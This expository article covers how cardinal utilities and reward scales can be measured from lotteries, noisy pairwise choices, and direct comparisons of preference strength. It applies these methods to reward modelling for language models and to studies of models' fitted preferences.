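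The designer can then extend the scale in equal steps. Suppose rewards A, B and C have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, and the person is indifferent between a coin flip for B or C and a coin flip for A or a new reward, D. Both flips must have the same expected utility, 0.75, so D has utility 1.5.

### Unknown probabilities and other kinds of mixture

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies when the probabilities are known. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) traces the usual terms to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 called this situation "risk" and used "uncertainty" for cases where the person does not know the probabilities.

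The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty in 1954. In his framework, a person chooses between acts, each of which determines an outcome for every possible state of the world. For example, taking an umbrella leaves the person dry if it rains and burdened if it doesn't. If the person's preferences over acts meet Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability distribution over states and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats the resulting theory, subjective expected utility, as the standard model of choice.

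Recovering utilities from choices between lotteries requires stronger assumptions. Ramsey's method works only if the person has a neutral proposition to use as a coin toss, and if for any given gamble there is a reward exactly as good. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that rationality cannot require either condition, and that it cannot require some of Savage's axioms either.

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler method by letting acts lead to lotteries with known probabilities, which can be used to measure a person's beliefs. If someone is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize with a known probability of 0.3, their probability of rain is 0.3. This works only if the prize is worth the same to them whether or not it rains, an assumption decision theorists call state independence. An umbrella would be a poor prize because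 it is worth more when it rains.

In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor also generalised the theorem from lotteries to any set in which any two members can be combined in any proportion, which they called a mixture space. They proved that if preferences over a mixture space meet versions of the same axioms, they have a utility function for which the utility of a mixture is the average of its parts' utilities, weighted by their proportions. The economist John Harsanyi later used their axioms in his work on utilitarianism, according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

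### Language models as acts

A language model can also be an act in Anscombe and Aumann's sense. Whitfill and Slocum use this correspondence to prove the form of reward they attribute to a developer:

| Decision theory | Language models |
|---|---|
| State of the world | Prompt |
| Outcome | Response |
| Act: a lottery over outcomes for each state | Model: a lottery over responses for each prompt |

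State independence would mean that a response has the same value whatever the prompt is. This is implausible, since the correct dose of a medicine is a good answer to a question about that medicine and a bad answer to a request for a poem. Whitfill and Slocum therefore use a version of the theorem without state independence, from a 1988 textbook by David Kreps. A developer's preference over models satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some reward r(x, y) represents it through the sum

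Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x.

Without state independence, the formula has no separate term for how often each prompt occurs, so r combines how common a prompt is with how much its answer matters. If a medical prompt counts three times as much as a style prompt, users might send it three times as often, or each answer might matter three times as much. Preferences over models would be the same in either case. The developer can choose between models without separating frequency from importance, but would need to separate them if the mix of prompts changed.

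This reward has one scale for all prompts but a separate zero for each. Suppose two reward functions rank every model the same way. If we mix two models half and half, each reward function gives the mixture a total halfway between the totals of the original models. The function that converts totals under one reward into totals under the other must therefore preserve averages, so it must be a straight line, whose slope is the common scale factor a. After this rescaling, the two totals differ by the same constant for every model. Changing a model's answer to one prompt cannot change this constant, so the two rewards must differ by the same offset, b(x), for every response to that prompt. The offset doesn't affect choices because every model receives it.

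Gambles across prompts can reveal the common scale, and one such question is enough to distinguish the two developers from the impossibility proof. One developer gained 3 from the better medical answer and 1 from the better style answer, and the other gained 1 and 3. Suppose each chooses between a model with the better style answer and the worse medical answer, and a model with the worse style answer that gives the better medical answer with probability p. The developer who cares more about medicine is indifferent at p = ⅓, because ⅓ × 3 = 1, while the other prefers the better style answer even at p = 1.

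Such questions are practical only when the models differ on few prompts. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to choose between two complete models.

The independence axiom also rules out some reasonable preferences over models. Suppose two prompts contain the same yes-or-no question in different words, and the developer only wants the answers to agree. They like "yes" to both and "no" to both equally, and dislike either pair of different answers. A half-and-half mixture of the two consistent models answers "yes" to each prompt half the time. So does a half-and-half mixture of the two inconsistent models, so the two mixtures are the same model. But independence implies that the mixture of consistent models is better than the mixture of inconsistent ones, which is a contradiction. So no sum of rewards for individual prompts can represent a preference for consistency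 between prompts.

### The Allais choices

The construction works only for people who satisfy the axioms, so the axioms need testing against real choices. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that many people make in a way that violates independence. The prizes were in millions of francs, and the gambles are easiest to compare as the results of drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

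| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, certain prize | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Choice 1, gamble | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Choice 2, likelier prize | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Choice 2, larger prize | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take the certain prize in choice 1 and the larger prize in choice 2. Taking the certain prize means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

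and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

Taking the larger prize in choice 2 means that

0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0) < 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives the same inequality with the sign reversed. No utilities can satisfy both. The table shows where independence fails, since the options in each choice differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where the two choices are identical.

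People disagree about whether this is a mistake. Savage reported that he first chose as Allais had predicted, then reversed his answer in choice 2 after comparing the gambles ticket by ticket. A defender of the original choices can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing. If these are different outcomes, the original choices don't violate independence. But then winning nothing has no single utility that a designer could measure in one lottery and use in another.

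The violations also occur with numbers other than Allais's. Fishburn, a decision theorist, described them as persistent and systematic across many later experiments. He noted that theorists responded with alternatives to expected utility that still respect stochastic dominance but allow preference patterns many people find reasonable.

### How consistent the measured utilities are

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) review how people depart from expected utility. People respond to how a question is worded, react more strongly to losses than to gains, and misjudge high and low probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory a better description of such behaviour.

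Prospect theory replaces each probability with a decision weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a weighting curve to people's choices about gains. On this curve, a 50% chance of the better of two prizes has a weight of about 0.42, and a 90% chance has a weight of about 0.71. If someone's choices follow this curve, the measured utility of an outcome depends on which questions the designer asks.

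Suppose this person finds reward X as good as a coin flip between the best prize and the worst, so the designer gives X a utility of 0.5. The person then finds reward Y as good as a coin flip between the best prize and X, so the designer gives Y a utility of 0.75. As a check, the designer asks what chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, would be as good as Y. The axioms require the answer to be 75%, but this person will answer about 86%. An agent that used 0.75 for Y would give up Y for an 80% chance of the best prize, and one that used 0.86 would refuse.

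People's actual answers fail checks of this kind. In 1985 John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker asked people for the certain amount that was as good as a gamble, and for the probability that would make a gamble as good as a certain amount. The two methods would give consistent answers if people followed the axioms, but the answers differed systematically.

Some of this distortion can be removed by asking different questions. In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed comparing several gaps with the same reference gap. Suppose an improvement on heads from x₀ to x₁ exactly makes up for a fixed loss on tails, and so does an improvement on heads from x₁ to x₂. As long as heads always gives the better prize, it has the same decision weight, w, in both comparisons, so

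w × (u(x₁) − u(x₀)) = w × (u(x₂) − u(x₁))

The weight cancels, so the two gaps are equal even if the person treats a 50% chance as 0.42. The method still relies on the person answering each question carefully, and an error in x₁ carries over into x₂.

There is little evidence about how well lottery questions work for rating language models, and Whitfill and Slocum list ratings inferred from lottery choices as future work.

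### Preferences with gaps

A different problem arises when the person has no preference to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Security and freedom may be incommensurable, meaning the person has no common measure for trading one against the other. They call the result a preferential gap, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

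A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. If someone is exactly indifferent between staying and moving, an extra €100 for moving should make them prefer to move. If it leaves them just as unsure, they were not indifferent.

A gap in the person's preferences prevents the designer from finding a single value for p. Suppose the person prefers the pharmacist to any guess that is right less than 60% of the time, prefers any guess that is right more than 95% of the time to the pharmacist, and has no view about guesses in between. Any utility for B from 0.6 to 0.95 then fits these preferences. Robert Aumann studied such cases in 1962 by dropping the completeness axiom. He showed that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, some utility function still gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever the person has a preference.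 But a lottery can now have a higher expected utility than another without the person preferring it.

A set of utilities can describe these preferences more accurately. One lottery is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility in the set. If it is higher under some and lower under others, the preferences have a gap and don't rank the two lotteries. In the example, the utilities in the set give B every value from 0.6 to 0.95. An assistant using this set would refer the person to the pharmacist rather than make a guess with a 50% chance of being right, but the set doesn't determine what it should do if the chance is 80%.

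The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences, because gaps can expose people to a money pump. Suppose someone has a gap between staying and moving. They could give up moving with a €100 bonus in order to stay, since neither is better, and then give up staying in order to move without the bonus. They would end up €100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that the person can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They would refuse to move without the bonus because they had already given up moving with it. A person with incomplete preferences can follow this rule as long as they remember their earlier choices.

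Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete. They worry that an AI system with a single utility function would steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference between them. They accept that a single scale can work in a narrow context, where people are usually willing to trade off their values. A person asking about a medicine may have no view on how democracy compares with wealth, but can probably say whether they would rather see a pharmacist or take a guess.

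### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Even when someone satisfies all the axioms, it is unclear what their utilities measure. Suppose they are indifferent between B and a guess that gives them A 60% of the time and C otherwise. Going from C to B may give them 60% of the benefit of going from C to A, or it may give them only 40%, and they are indifferent because they dislike risk. Their choices between lotteries would be the same either way.

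Ellsberg argued in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is a different concept from the measurable satisfaction earlier economists had in mind, and that the two need not agree. HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a history of the theory's reception, calls it misleading to conclude that the utilities in the expected utility formula measure preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves claimed little more than to have defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

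The dispute became important in ethics because Harsanyi used these utilities to argue for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown that the utilities measure well-being. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out John Weymark's formal version of this objection. Any increasing function of expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order. For example, if we square expected utility, the 60% guess and B are both worth 0.36 and a coin flip is worth 0.25, so the person's choices stay the same, but the ratio between the gaps changes. The gap from C to B is 1.5 times the gap from B to A if B is at 0.6, and about 0.56 times if B is at 0.36.

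The proof of uniqueness excludes the squared scale because it requires a lottery's value to be the average of its outcomes' values. On the squared scale, a coin flip between outcomes valued at 0 and 1 has a value of 0.25, not the average of 0.5. Sen and Weymark ask why a measure of well-being should have to meet this requirement.

Harsanyi replied that he could not see what Sen gained by using the utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them a measure of welfare. Greaves quotes an imaginary dialogue by Sen in which one speaker asks what the alternative numbers mean if they do not correspond to observed behaviour, and the other answers that they come from introspection. Greaves rejects both the view that a quantity has meaning only if there is a procedure for measuring it and the view that intuition alone is enough to give it meaning. She argues that before decision theory, words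 such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. In her view, the dispute is about what the words mean, and Sen has not found an error in Harsanyi's reasoning.

Her argument holds only if there is no well-established scale that the utilities could get wrong. If people can compare improvements directly, and their answers are consistent with each other but not with their choices under risk, the two methods measure different things, whatever we call them. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers two attempts to answer Sen's objection. He accepts that the first, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not think it gives a compelling ethical reason to treat the utilities as cardinal. The second, by Broome, assumes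 comparisons of strength of preference in addition to the axioms.

In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2022, revised 2026), Dietrich argues that natural assumptions about welfare lead to a different measure from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. He claims that this measure captures the intensity of welfare even though it too uses only ordinal evidence, such as choices or people's reports of when they are better off.

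Whether B's utility of 0.6 partly reflects a dislike of risk matters for some reward design tasks and not for others. If an assistant takes risks on behalf of one person and should choose as that person would, it should put B at 0.6 either way. But suppose the assistant serves two people with these preferences, and its designers must choose between sending both to the pharmacist and giving one the right dose and the other a wrong one. No chance is involved, so a dislike of risk seems irrelevant. If the designers add up the utilities from lottery choices, sending both to the pharmacist scores 1.2 and the alternative scores 1. If they add up the benefits instead, and B provides only 40% of the benefit of A, sending both to the pharmacist scores 0.8, so they should choose the alternative.

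## Utilities from noisy choices

A lottery question measures a gap in utility using probabilities the designer chooses. Probabilities can also come from a person's inconsistency, because people contradict their earlier choices more often when two options are close in quality.

Psychologists first used this idea to measure sensations by how often people could tell two stimuli apart. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) finds it in a 1936 economics article by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who described a consumer's hesitation by the probability of judging one option greater than another when the same choice is repeated. Economists almost entirely ignored the proposal until the 1950s.

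### Random utility

A random utility model gives each option a fixed utility plus a random error, or noise, that takes a new value each time the person considers the option. The person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment, so they choose x over y when

u(x) + noise on x > u(y) + noise on y

If the noise on each option is independent and has the same distribution, the probability of choosing x depends only on the gap between the two utilities:

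P(x ≻ y) = F(u(x) − u(y))

The link function F rises with the utility gap between the two options, and F(0) is ½ because a person with no preference is equally likely to pick either one.

The shape of F depends on the noise. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The difference between two independent normal noise terms is also normal, so if we take its standard deviation as the unit of utility, F is the cumulative normal curve. The better option then wins 84% of the choices when the utility gap is 1, and 98% when it is 2.

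The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the logistic curve instead:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

With the logistic curve, utility gaps of 1 and 2 give the better option a 73% and 88% chance of being chosen. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, explain that this curve results from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a bell shape with a longer tail on one side. They also consider exponential noise, which produces a third link function, the Laplace curve.

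### From choices to a reward model

If a labeller picks one response over another in 73 of 100 trials, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 0.99. A reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so engineers look for the rewards that make the whole record of choices most probable. Let d be the winner's reward minus the loser's in one comparison. The model gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The probability of all the choices together is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

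−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−d))) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic loss that engineers minimise when training a reward model. It is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the winner's reward is 3 higher and 3.05 when it is 3 lower. Its slope is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so a choice changes the rewards a lot when p is near 0 and hardly at all when p is near 1. For one pair compared many times, the loss is lowest when p equals the observed frequency, which gives the same 0.99 as before.

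Utility gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose a person picks the right dose (A) over the pharmacist (B) 73% of the time, and the pharmacist over a wrong dose (C) 99% of the time. The two gaps are 0.99 and 4.60, so A is 5.59 above C even if nobody compared them directly. If such chains connect every option to every other, exact frequencies and a known link function determine all the utilities up to a single constant added to all of them. Options with no chain between them have separate constants, as responses to different prompts do in RLHF.

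The noise sets the unit of utility, so we can no longer choose it freely. A Bradley–Terry gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-utility option 73% of the time, so careless labellers seem to have weaker preferences than careful ones. If carelessness doubles the noise, accuracy on a pair that a careful labeller gets right 88% of the time drops to 73%, and the fitted gap drops from 2 to 1. Mikkola and colleagues therefore treat knowing both the type and the level of the noise as necessary for exact recovery.

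If the noise level is the same for every comparison, an error in estimating it only rescales the utilities. If the level varies by topic, assuming a single level also distorts the utilities' relative sizes. For example, laypeople might pick the correct dose over a wrong one only 60% of the time, because they can't tell which is correct, but pick the better of two poems 90% of the time. The fitted utility gap would then be 0.41 for the doses and 2.2 for the poems, even though getting the dose right matters far more.

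### How much depends on the link function

Different link functions turn the same frequencies into different utilities. The table uses the frequencies above, 73% for A over B and 99% for B over C. The last column gives B's utility on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1.

| Link function | Gap from B to A | Gap from C to B | Ratio of the gaps | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 2.33 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
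| Logistic | 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| Laplace | 0.62 | 3.91 | 6.3 | 0.86 |

The gaps in different rows have different units, but we can compare their ratios. All three curves fit the two frequencies perfectly, yet the ratios differ enough to change a decision. If an assistant's guess would be right 81% of the time, the logistic utilities favour the pharmacist and the normal utilities favour the guess.

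A third frequency, how often the person picks C over A, could distinguish the three curves. It should be 1.6 times in a thousand under the normal curve, 3.7 under the logistic and 5.4 under the Laplace. Detecting these differences would take thousands of comparisons of the same two answers, and nobody judges a pair afresh after seeing it that often.

The choice between the normal and logistic curves matters much less for pairs of options that are close in utility. For choice frequencies of 55% and 65%, both curves put the second utility gap at 3.1 times the first. A designer who is unsure which curve to use can therefore measure a large gap by adding up small ones, if there are suitable options in between.

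Whitfill and Slocum argue that real preferences do not fit the logistic curve. The prices their labellers put on improvements had a more peaked distribution than the logistic, with thinner tails. This is only indirect evidence about the link function. The Bradley–Terry model predicts how judgments of a single pair vary, but Whitfill and Slocum's distribution combines over 25,000 pairs, and the true utility gaps within those pairs may follow any distribution.

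### Cardinal utility from the order of the frequencies

With enough options, we don't need to know the link function. Gerard Debreu proved this in 1958, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. His theorem concerns a utility function for which

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. Only the order of the probabilities matters here. If the person picks a over b more often than c over d, the first gap is larger, whatever the curve that connects gaps to frequencies.

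The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak summarise Debreu's conditions in their own work on the subject, *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958). Every choice probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and three further conditions must hold:

- If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). Davidson and Marschak call this the quadruple condition. It follows from rearranging u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) into u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).
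- There are no holes in the set of options. If the person picks b over a 80% of the time and c over a 60% of the time, then for every frequency in between, they pick some option over a exactly that often.
- P(x, z) changes continuously with P(x, y) and P(y, z).

The utility function then exists and is unique except for its zero and unit, so it is cardinal.

A designer could construct the utility scale by finding midpoints. Let C be at 0 and A at 1. If the person picks A over some answer M exactly as often as they pick M over C, the two utility gaps are equal, so M belongs at 0.5. A midpoint between M and A belongs at 0.75, and the designer can use further midpoints to place any other answer as precisely as they like.

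Three options give much less information. Since 99% is more than 73%, the gap from C to B is larger than the gap from B to A, so B's utility is above 0.5, but the order of the frequencies doesn't narrow it further. Davidson and Marschak ran their experiments on money wagers, and amounts of money are nearly continuous. A medical question, however, may have no answer that lies exactly halfway between two others.

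The theory implies strong stochastic transitivity, which researchers can test on any three options. If a person picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c more than half the time, they must pick a over c at least as often as the higher of those two frequencies. In the medical example, they must pick A over C at least 99% of the time. Davidson and Marschak show that for a set of exactly three options, this condition is also sufficient for a utility function to exist.

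Their proof of a related theorem builds on axioms by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) count stochastic choice and choice under uncertainty among his routes to cardinal utility, and see him as working against the ordinalism that dominated economics.

### What an unknown noise distribution still allows

Even without a rich set of options, a learner who does not know the link function can recover the order. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, assume that the noise has the same distribution for every item and a variance of at most V. They also assume that the distribution is log-concave, which is true of a large family of single-peaked curves that includes the normal and the logistic. In their main setting, a person repeatedly ranks all the items. If one item's utility is higher than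 another's by ε, it ranks above the other with a probability of at least

½ + ½ × min(⅔, ε / √(6V))

With V = 1 and a utility gap of 0.5, the better item wins at least 60% of comparisons between the two. The algorithm collects rankings until it can reliably detect an advantage of this size. With high probability, its final ranking reverses only pairs whose utilities differ by less than ε.

The inequality limits some of the gaps between utilities, although the algorithm does not estimate the utilities themselves. With V = 1, a win rate of 60% means the gap is at most 0.49, whatever the exact shape of the noise. But the expression never exceeds 5/6, so it sets no upper limit on the gap for win rates above 83%.

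### Choices that never vary

All these methods need noise. If a perfectly consistent labeller always ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, the logistic loss for each comparison keeps falling as the reward gap grows but never reaches zero, so training pushes the rewards apart without limit. In general, the Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit only if, however we divide the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A perfectly consistent ranking fails this condition because its top option never loses.

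In practice the rewards stay finite because engineers stop training early or add regularisation, a penalty on large values. The spacing between the rewards then comes from the penalty. Suppose each pair from A, B and C appears once, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared rewards. The best fit gives A, B and C rewards of 1.3, 0 and −1.3. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum, the rewards are 2.9, 0 and −2.9. B is exactly halfway between A and C in both cases, whether the labeller's utility for it is 0.9 or 0.1.

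The selection of pairs also affects the spacing. If the labeller compares A with B ten times, B with C once, and A with C never, the first penalty gives a gap of 3.0 from B to A and 0.8 from C to B. B is now at 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, although the labeller's preferences have not changed and every answer still agrees with the ranking.

A small neural network trained on error-free comparisons from an ordered list similarly ended up with roughly equal steps in value between neighbouring items. The data contained only the order, so the equal steps came from the training. When a tenth of the choices were random, the network still recovered the order. When some of the choices formed a loop, it gave the items in the loop similar values. If a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A, once each, the best Bradley–Terry fit likewise gives all three the same reward, as if the person had no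 preference between them.

### One label per pair

Even when labellers are inconsistent, the data may not show it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses to a prompt. The observed choice frequency for each pair is then either 0% or 100%, so estimating the utility gap requires further information, such as how long the labeller took to decide or a pattern shared with other pairs.

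Reward models rely on patterns shared across prompts. Suppose 100 prompts each have a formal answer and a casual one, and the labeller prefers the formal answer on 73 of them. A reward model that detects only formality will learn a reward gap of 0.99 between the two answers for every prompt. But the labeller may be perfectly consistent, always preferring formal answers for business questions and casual answers for everything else. The 73% then reflects the mix of prompts, and the gap measures only how well formality predicts the labeller's choice. The same problem arises when the labels come from many people with different tastes.

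Patterns across pairs can also provide cardinal information if the designer knows the form of the utility function. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of accuracy and style, with weights that add up to 1. If a labeller is indifferent between a gain of 0.2 in accuracy and a gain of 0.6 in style, the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.6. The designer can find this point of indifference by offering different trade-offs, even if the labeller never makes a mistake.

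The designer has to choose the right pairs, though. If one answer in each pair is better in both respects, every set of weights predicts the choices equally well. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove more generally that when pairs arrive at random and there is no noise, an algorithm can efficiently learn to predict a person's choices, but for many distributions of pairs it cannot efficiently learn the weights. So a reward model can predict held-out comparisons very well and still have the wrong weights. If the algorithm chooses the pairs, it can learn the weights even with noise. This method also requires the designer to know which features the utility depends on, whereas a reward model for a language model has to learn those features as well.

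### Small improvements that always win

Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous health advice. Either corrected version would beat its original nearly every time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same value.

Davidson and Marschak described this problem in 1958. A person will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and always choose $5,000 over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal gaps in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. They quote an old rule from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, that differences people notice equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Leaving such pairs out does not make the theorem apply, because its conditions must hold for every pair in the set. They had no version of the theorem that allows for choices that people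 always make the same way.

More repetitions would not help much with the spelling error. Two answers that differ in one word share nearly everything that could make judgments vary, such as the difficulty of the topic or the labeller's mood. The shared noise cancels out, so even a tiny difference in utility decides the choice. This violates the assumption that the noise in each option is independent.

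He and Natenzon (2023) study models without that assumption, in which the frequency depends on the utility gap divided by the distance between the options, a measure of how different they are. For example, the spelling pair might have a gap of 0.05 and a distance of 0.02, and the medical pair a gap of 5 and a distance of 2. Both ratios are 2.5, so with a normal curve both frequencies are 99.4%, although one gap is a hundred times the other. To recover the gaps from the frequencies, a designer would also need to know the distances.

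He and Natenzon prove that these models have only one testable implication, a weaker form of stochastic transitivity. Roughly, if a person usually picks a over b and b over c, they must pick a over c at least as often as the less frequent of those two choices. Choices can therefore fail Davidson and Marschak's test and still fit a model with one utility for each option.

### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

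Researchers have also applied Thurstone's method to the choices of language models. For *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and sampled several answers. Then they fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, using

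P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This version lets the noise be greater for some outcomes than for others.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. In choosing pairs for each new round, they favoured outcomes with few comparisons so far and pairs whose estimated utilities were close. Choice frequencies give the most information about the size of a utility gap when the gap is small.

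The choices became more consistent as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas coin flips would produce cycles in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. These results are mainly evidence of how the models rank outcomes, since utilities with quite different spacing could predict the same choices.

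The researchers tested the spacing of the utilities with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the models' choices and compared it with the expected utility of its outcomes. The average difference was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The trend was similar when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, for example in an election. In those cases, the correlation between MMLU score and error was −0.68.

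The lottery test is the study's best evidence for treating the utilities as cardinal. If the normal curve had badly distorted the spacing, there would be no obvious reason for the lotteries' utilities to approach the expected ones. But the trend is only that more capable models have smaller errors than less capable ones, and they can still fail to satisfy expected utility.

The spacing between utilities is harder to interpret for more capable models because they were more decisive, and the closer a choice frequency gets to 0% or 100%, the less it reveals about the size of the gap. Some of the apparent noise could also be a preference for a position, which would distort the spacing too. A model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time once the researchers had swapped the order, so the fitted utilities would make it look indifferent between all 500 outcomes. However, Mazeika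 and colleagues found that utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when they changed the language, the wording or the option labels.

In their most striking result, they estimated that GPT-4o treats about ten lives in the United States as equal in value to one life in Japan. This exchange rate does not require cardinal utility, because it depends only on which outcomes are equally good, which a ranking can show. The estimate does depend on a logarithmic curve they fitted to the utilities of different numbers of lives. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same Thurstonian method to study models' preferences about education.

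### Conflict within one person

Random utility models assume that a person has a settled preference and that inconsistent answers are noise around it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies people who have several priorities and no settled way of trading them off. Each priority is a complete ranking of the rules that an automated system might follow.

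In one of their examples, a person must choose whether a trolley hits a thousand strangers or their own mother. Their priorities of saving as many people as possible and saving family give them strong reasons for opposite choices, so they may answer arbitrarily. If they pick each side half the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two outcomes equal utility, just as it would for a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag, where neither option matters.

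A small improvement, like the extra €100 for moving abroad, could tell these cases apart. If there were 1,010 strangers, the person might be just as torn and still split their answers evenly, so the model would give the ten extra lives a value of zero. Another person might find the choice just as hard but always choose family. Their answers would never vary, so the fitted utility gap would grow without limit.

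Flanigan and Si prove that the usual random utility models, including Bradley–Terry, are a special case of their own model. The special case requires that each priority can be applied to one decision without knowing what the system does elsewhere, and that the evidence from all the priorities reduces to a single difference in scores. A priority for not harming one group disproportionately fails the first requirement, because nobody can tell from one trolley case whether the harm is disproportionate. Some priorities of this kind have no effect on comparisons of individual cases, so a learner could not detect them from those comparisons even with unlimited data.

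To measure the effect of conflicts between priorities, Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved them at random, with a bias, or by always putting one priority first. The learning algorithm assumed a standard response model, and its accuracy fell considerably on some measures and modestly on others. The algorithm needed substantially fewer questions when the simulated people could report that they were undecided, even if they did not say whether they were torn or indifferent.

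## Asking directly how strong a preference is

A designer can infer the gaps between utilities from lotteries and inconsistent choices, or ask a person to compare the gaps directly. In the medical example, the designer would ask whether going from a wrong dose (C) to the pharmacist (B) is a bigger improvement than going from the pharmacist to the right dose (A).

### Comparing improvements

Difference measurement is the theory of what such answers imply. It starts from judgments that the step from B to A is at least as large as the step from D to C. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet published axioms for these judgments in 1955. Suppes, David Krantz, Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky gave another version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), and Veronika Köbberling's *Strength of Preference and Cardinal Utility* (2006) is a later treatment.

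The 1971 version has five axioms:

- The person's judgments rank all steps completely and transitively.
- Turning two steps around reverses their order. If B to A is at least as large a gain as D to C, then A to B is at least as large a loss as C to D.
- Steps add up. If C to B is at least as large as F to E, and B to A is at least as large as E to D, then C to A is at least as large as F to D.
- A copy of the smaller of two steps fits inside the larger one. Some option lies exactly the smaller step above the bottom of the larger one, and another lies exactly the smaller step below its top.
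- No step is infinitely larger than another, so enough equal steps laid end to end will cover any gap.

If these hold, there is a utility function for which the step from B to A is at least as large as the step from D to C exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D). It is unique except for its zero and unit. To see why, suppose the person can name eight answers that divide the gap from C to B into nine equal steps, and judges the step from B to A equal to each of them. Any utility function that represents these judgments must give all ten steps the same size, so if C is at 0 and A is at 1, B is at 0.9. If a gap is not a whole number of steps, smaller steps give a closer approximation.

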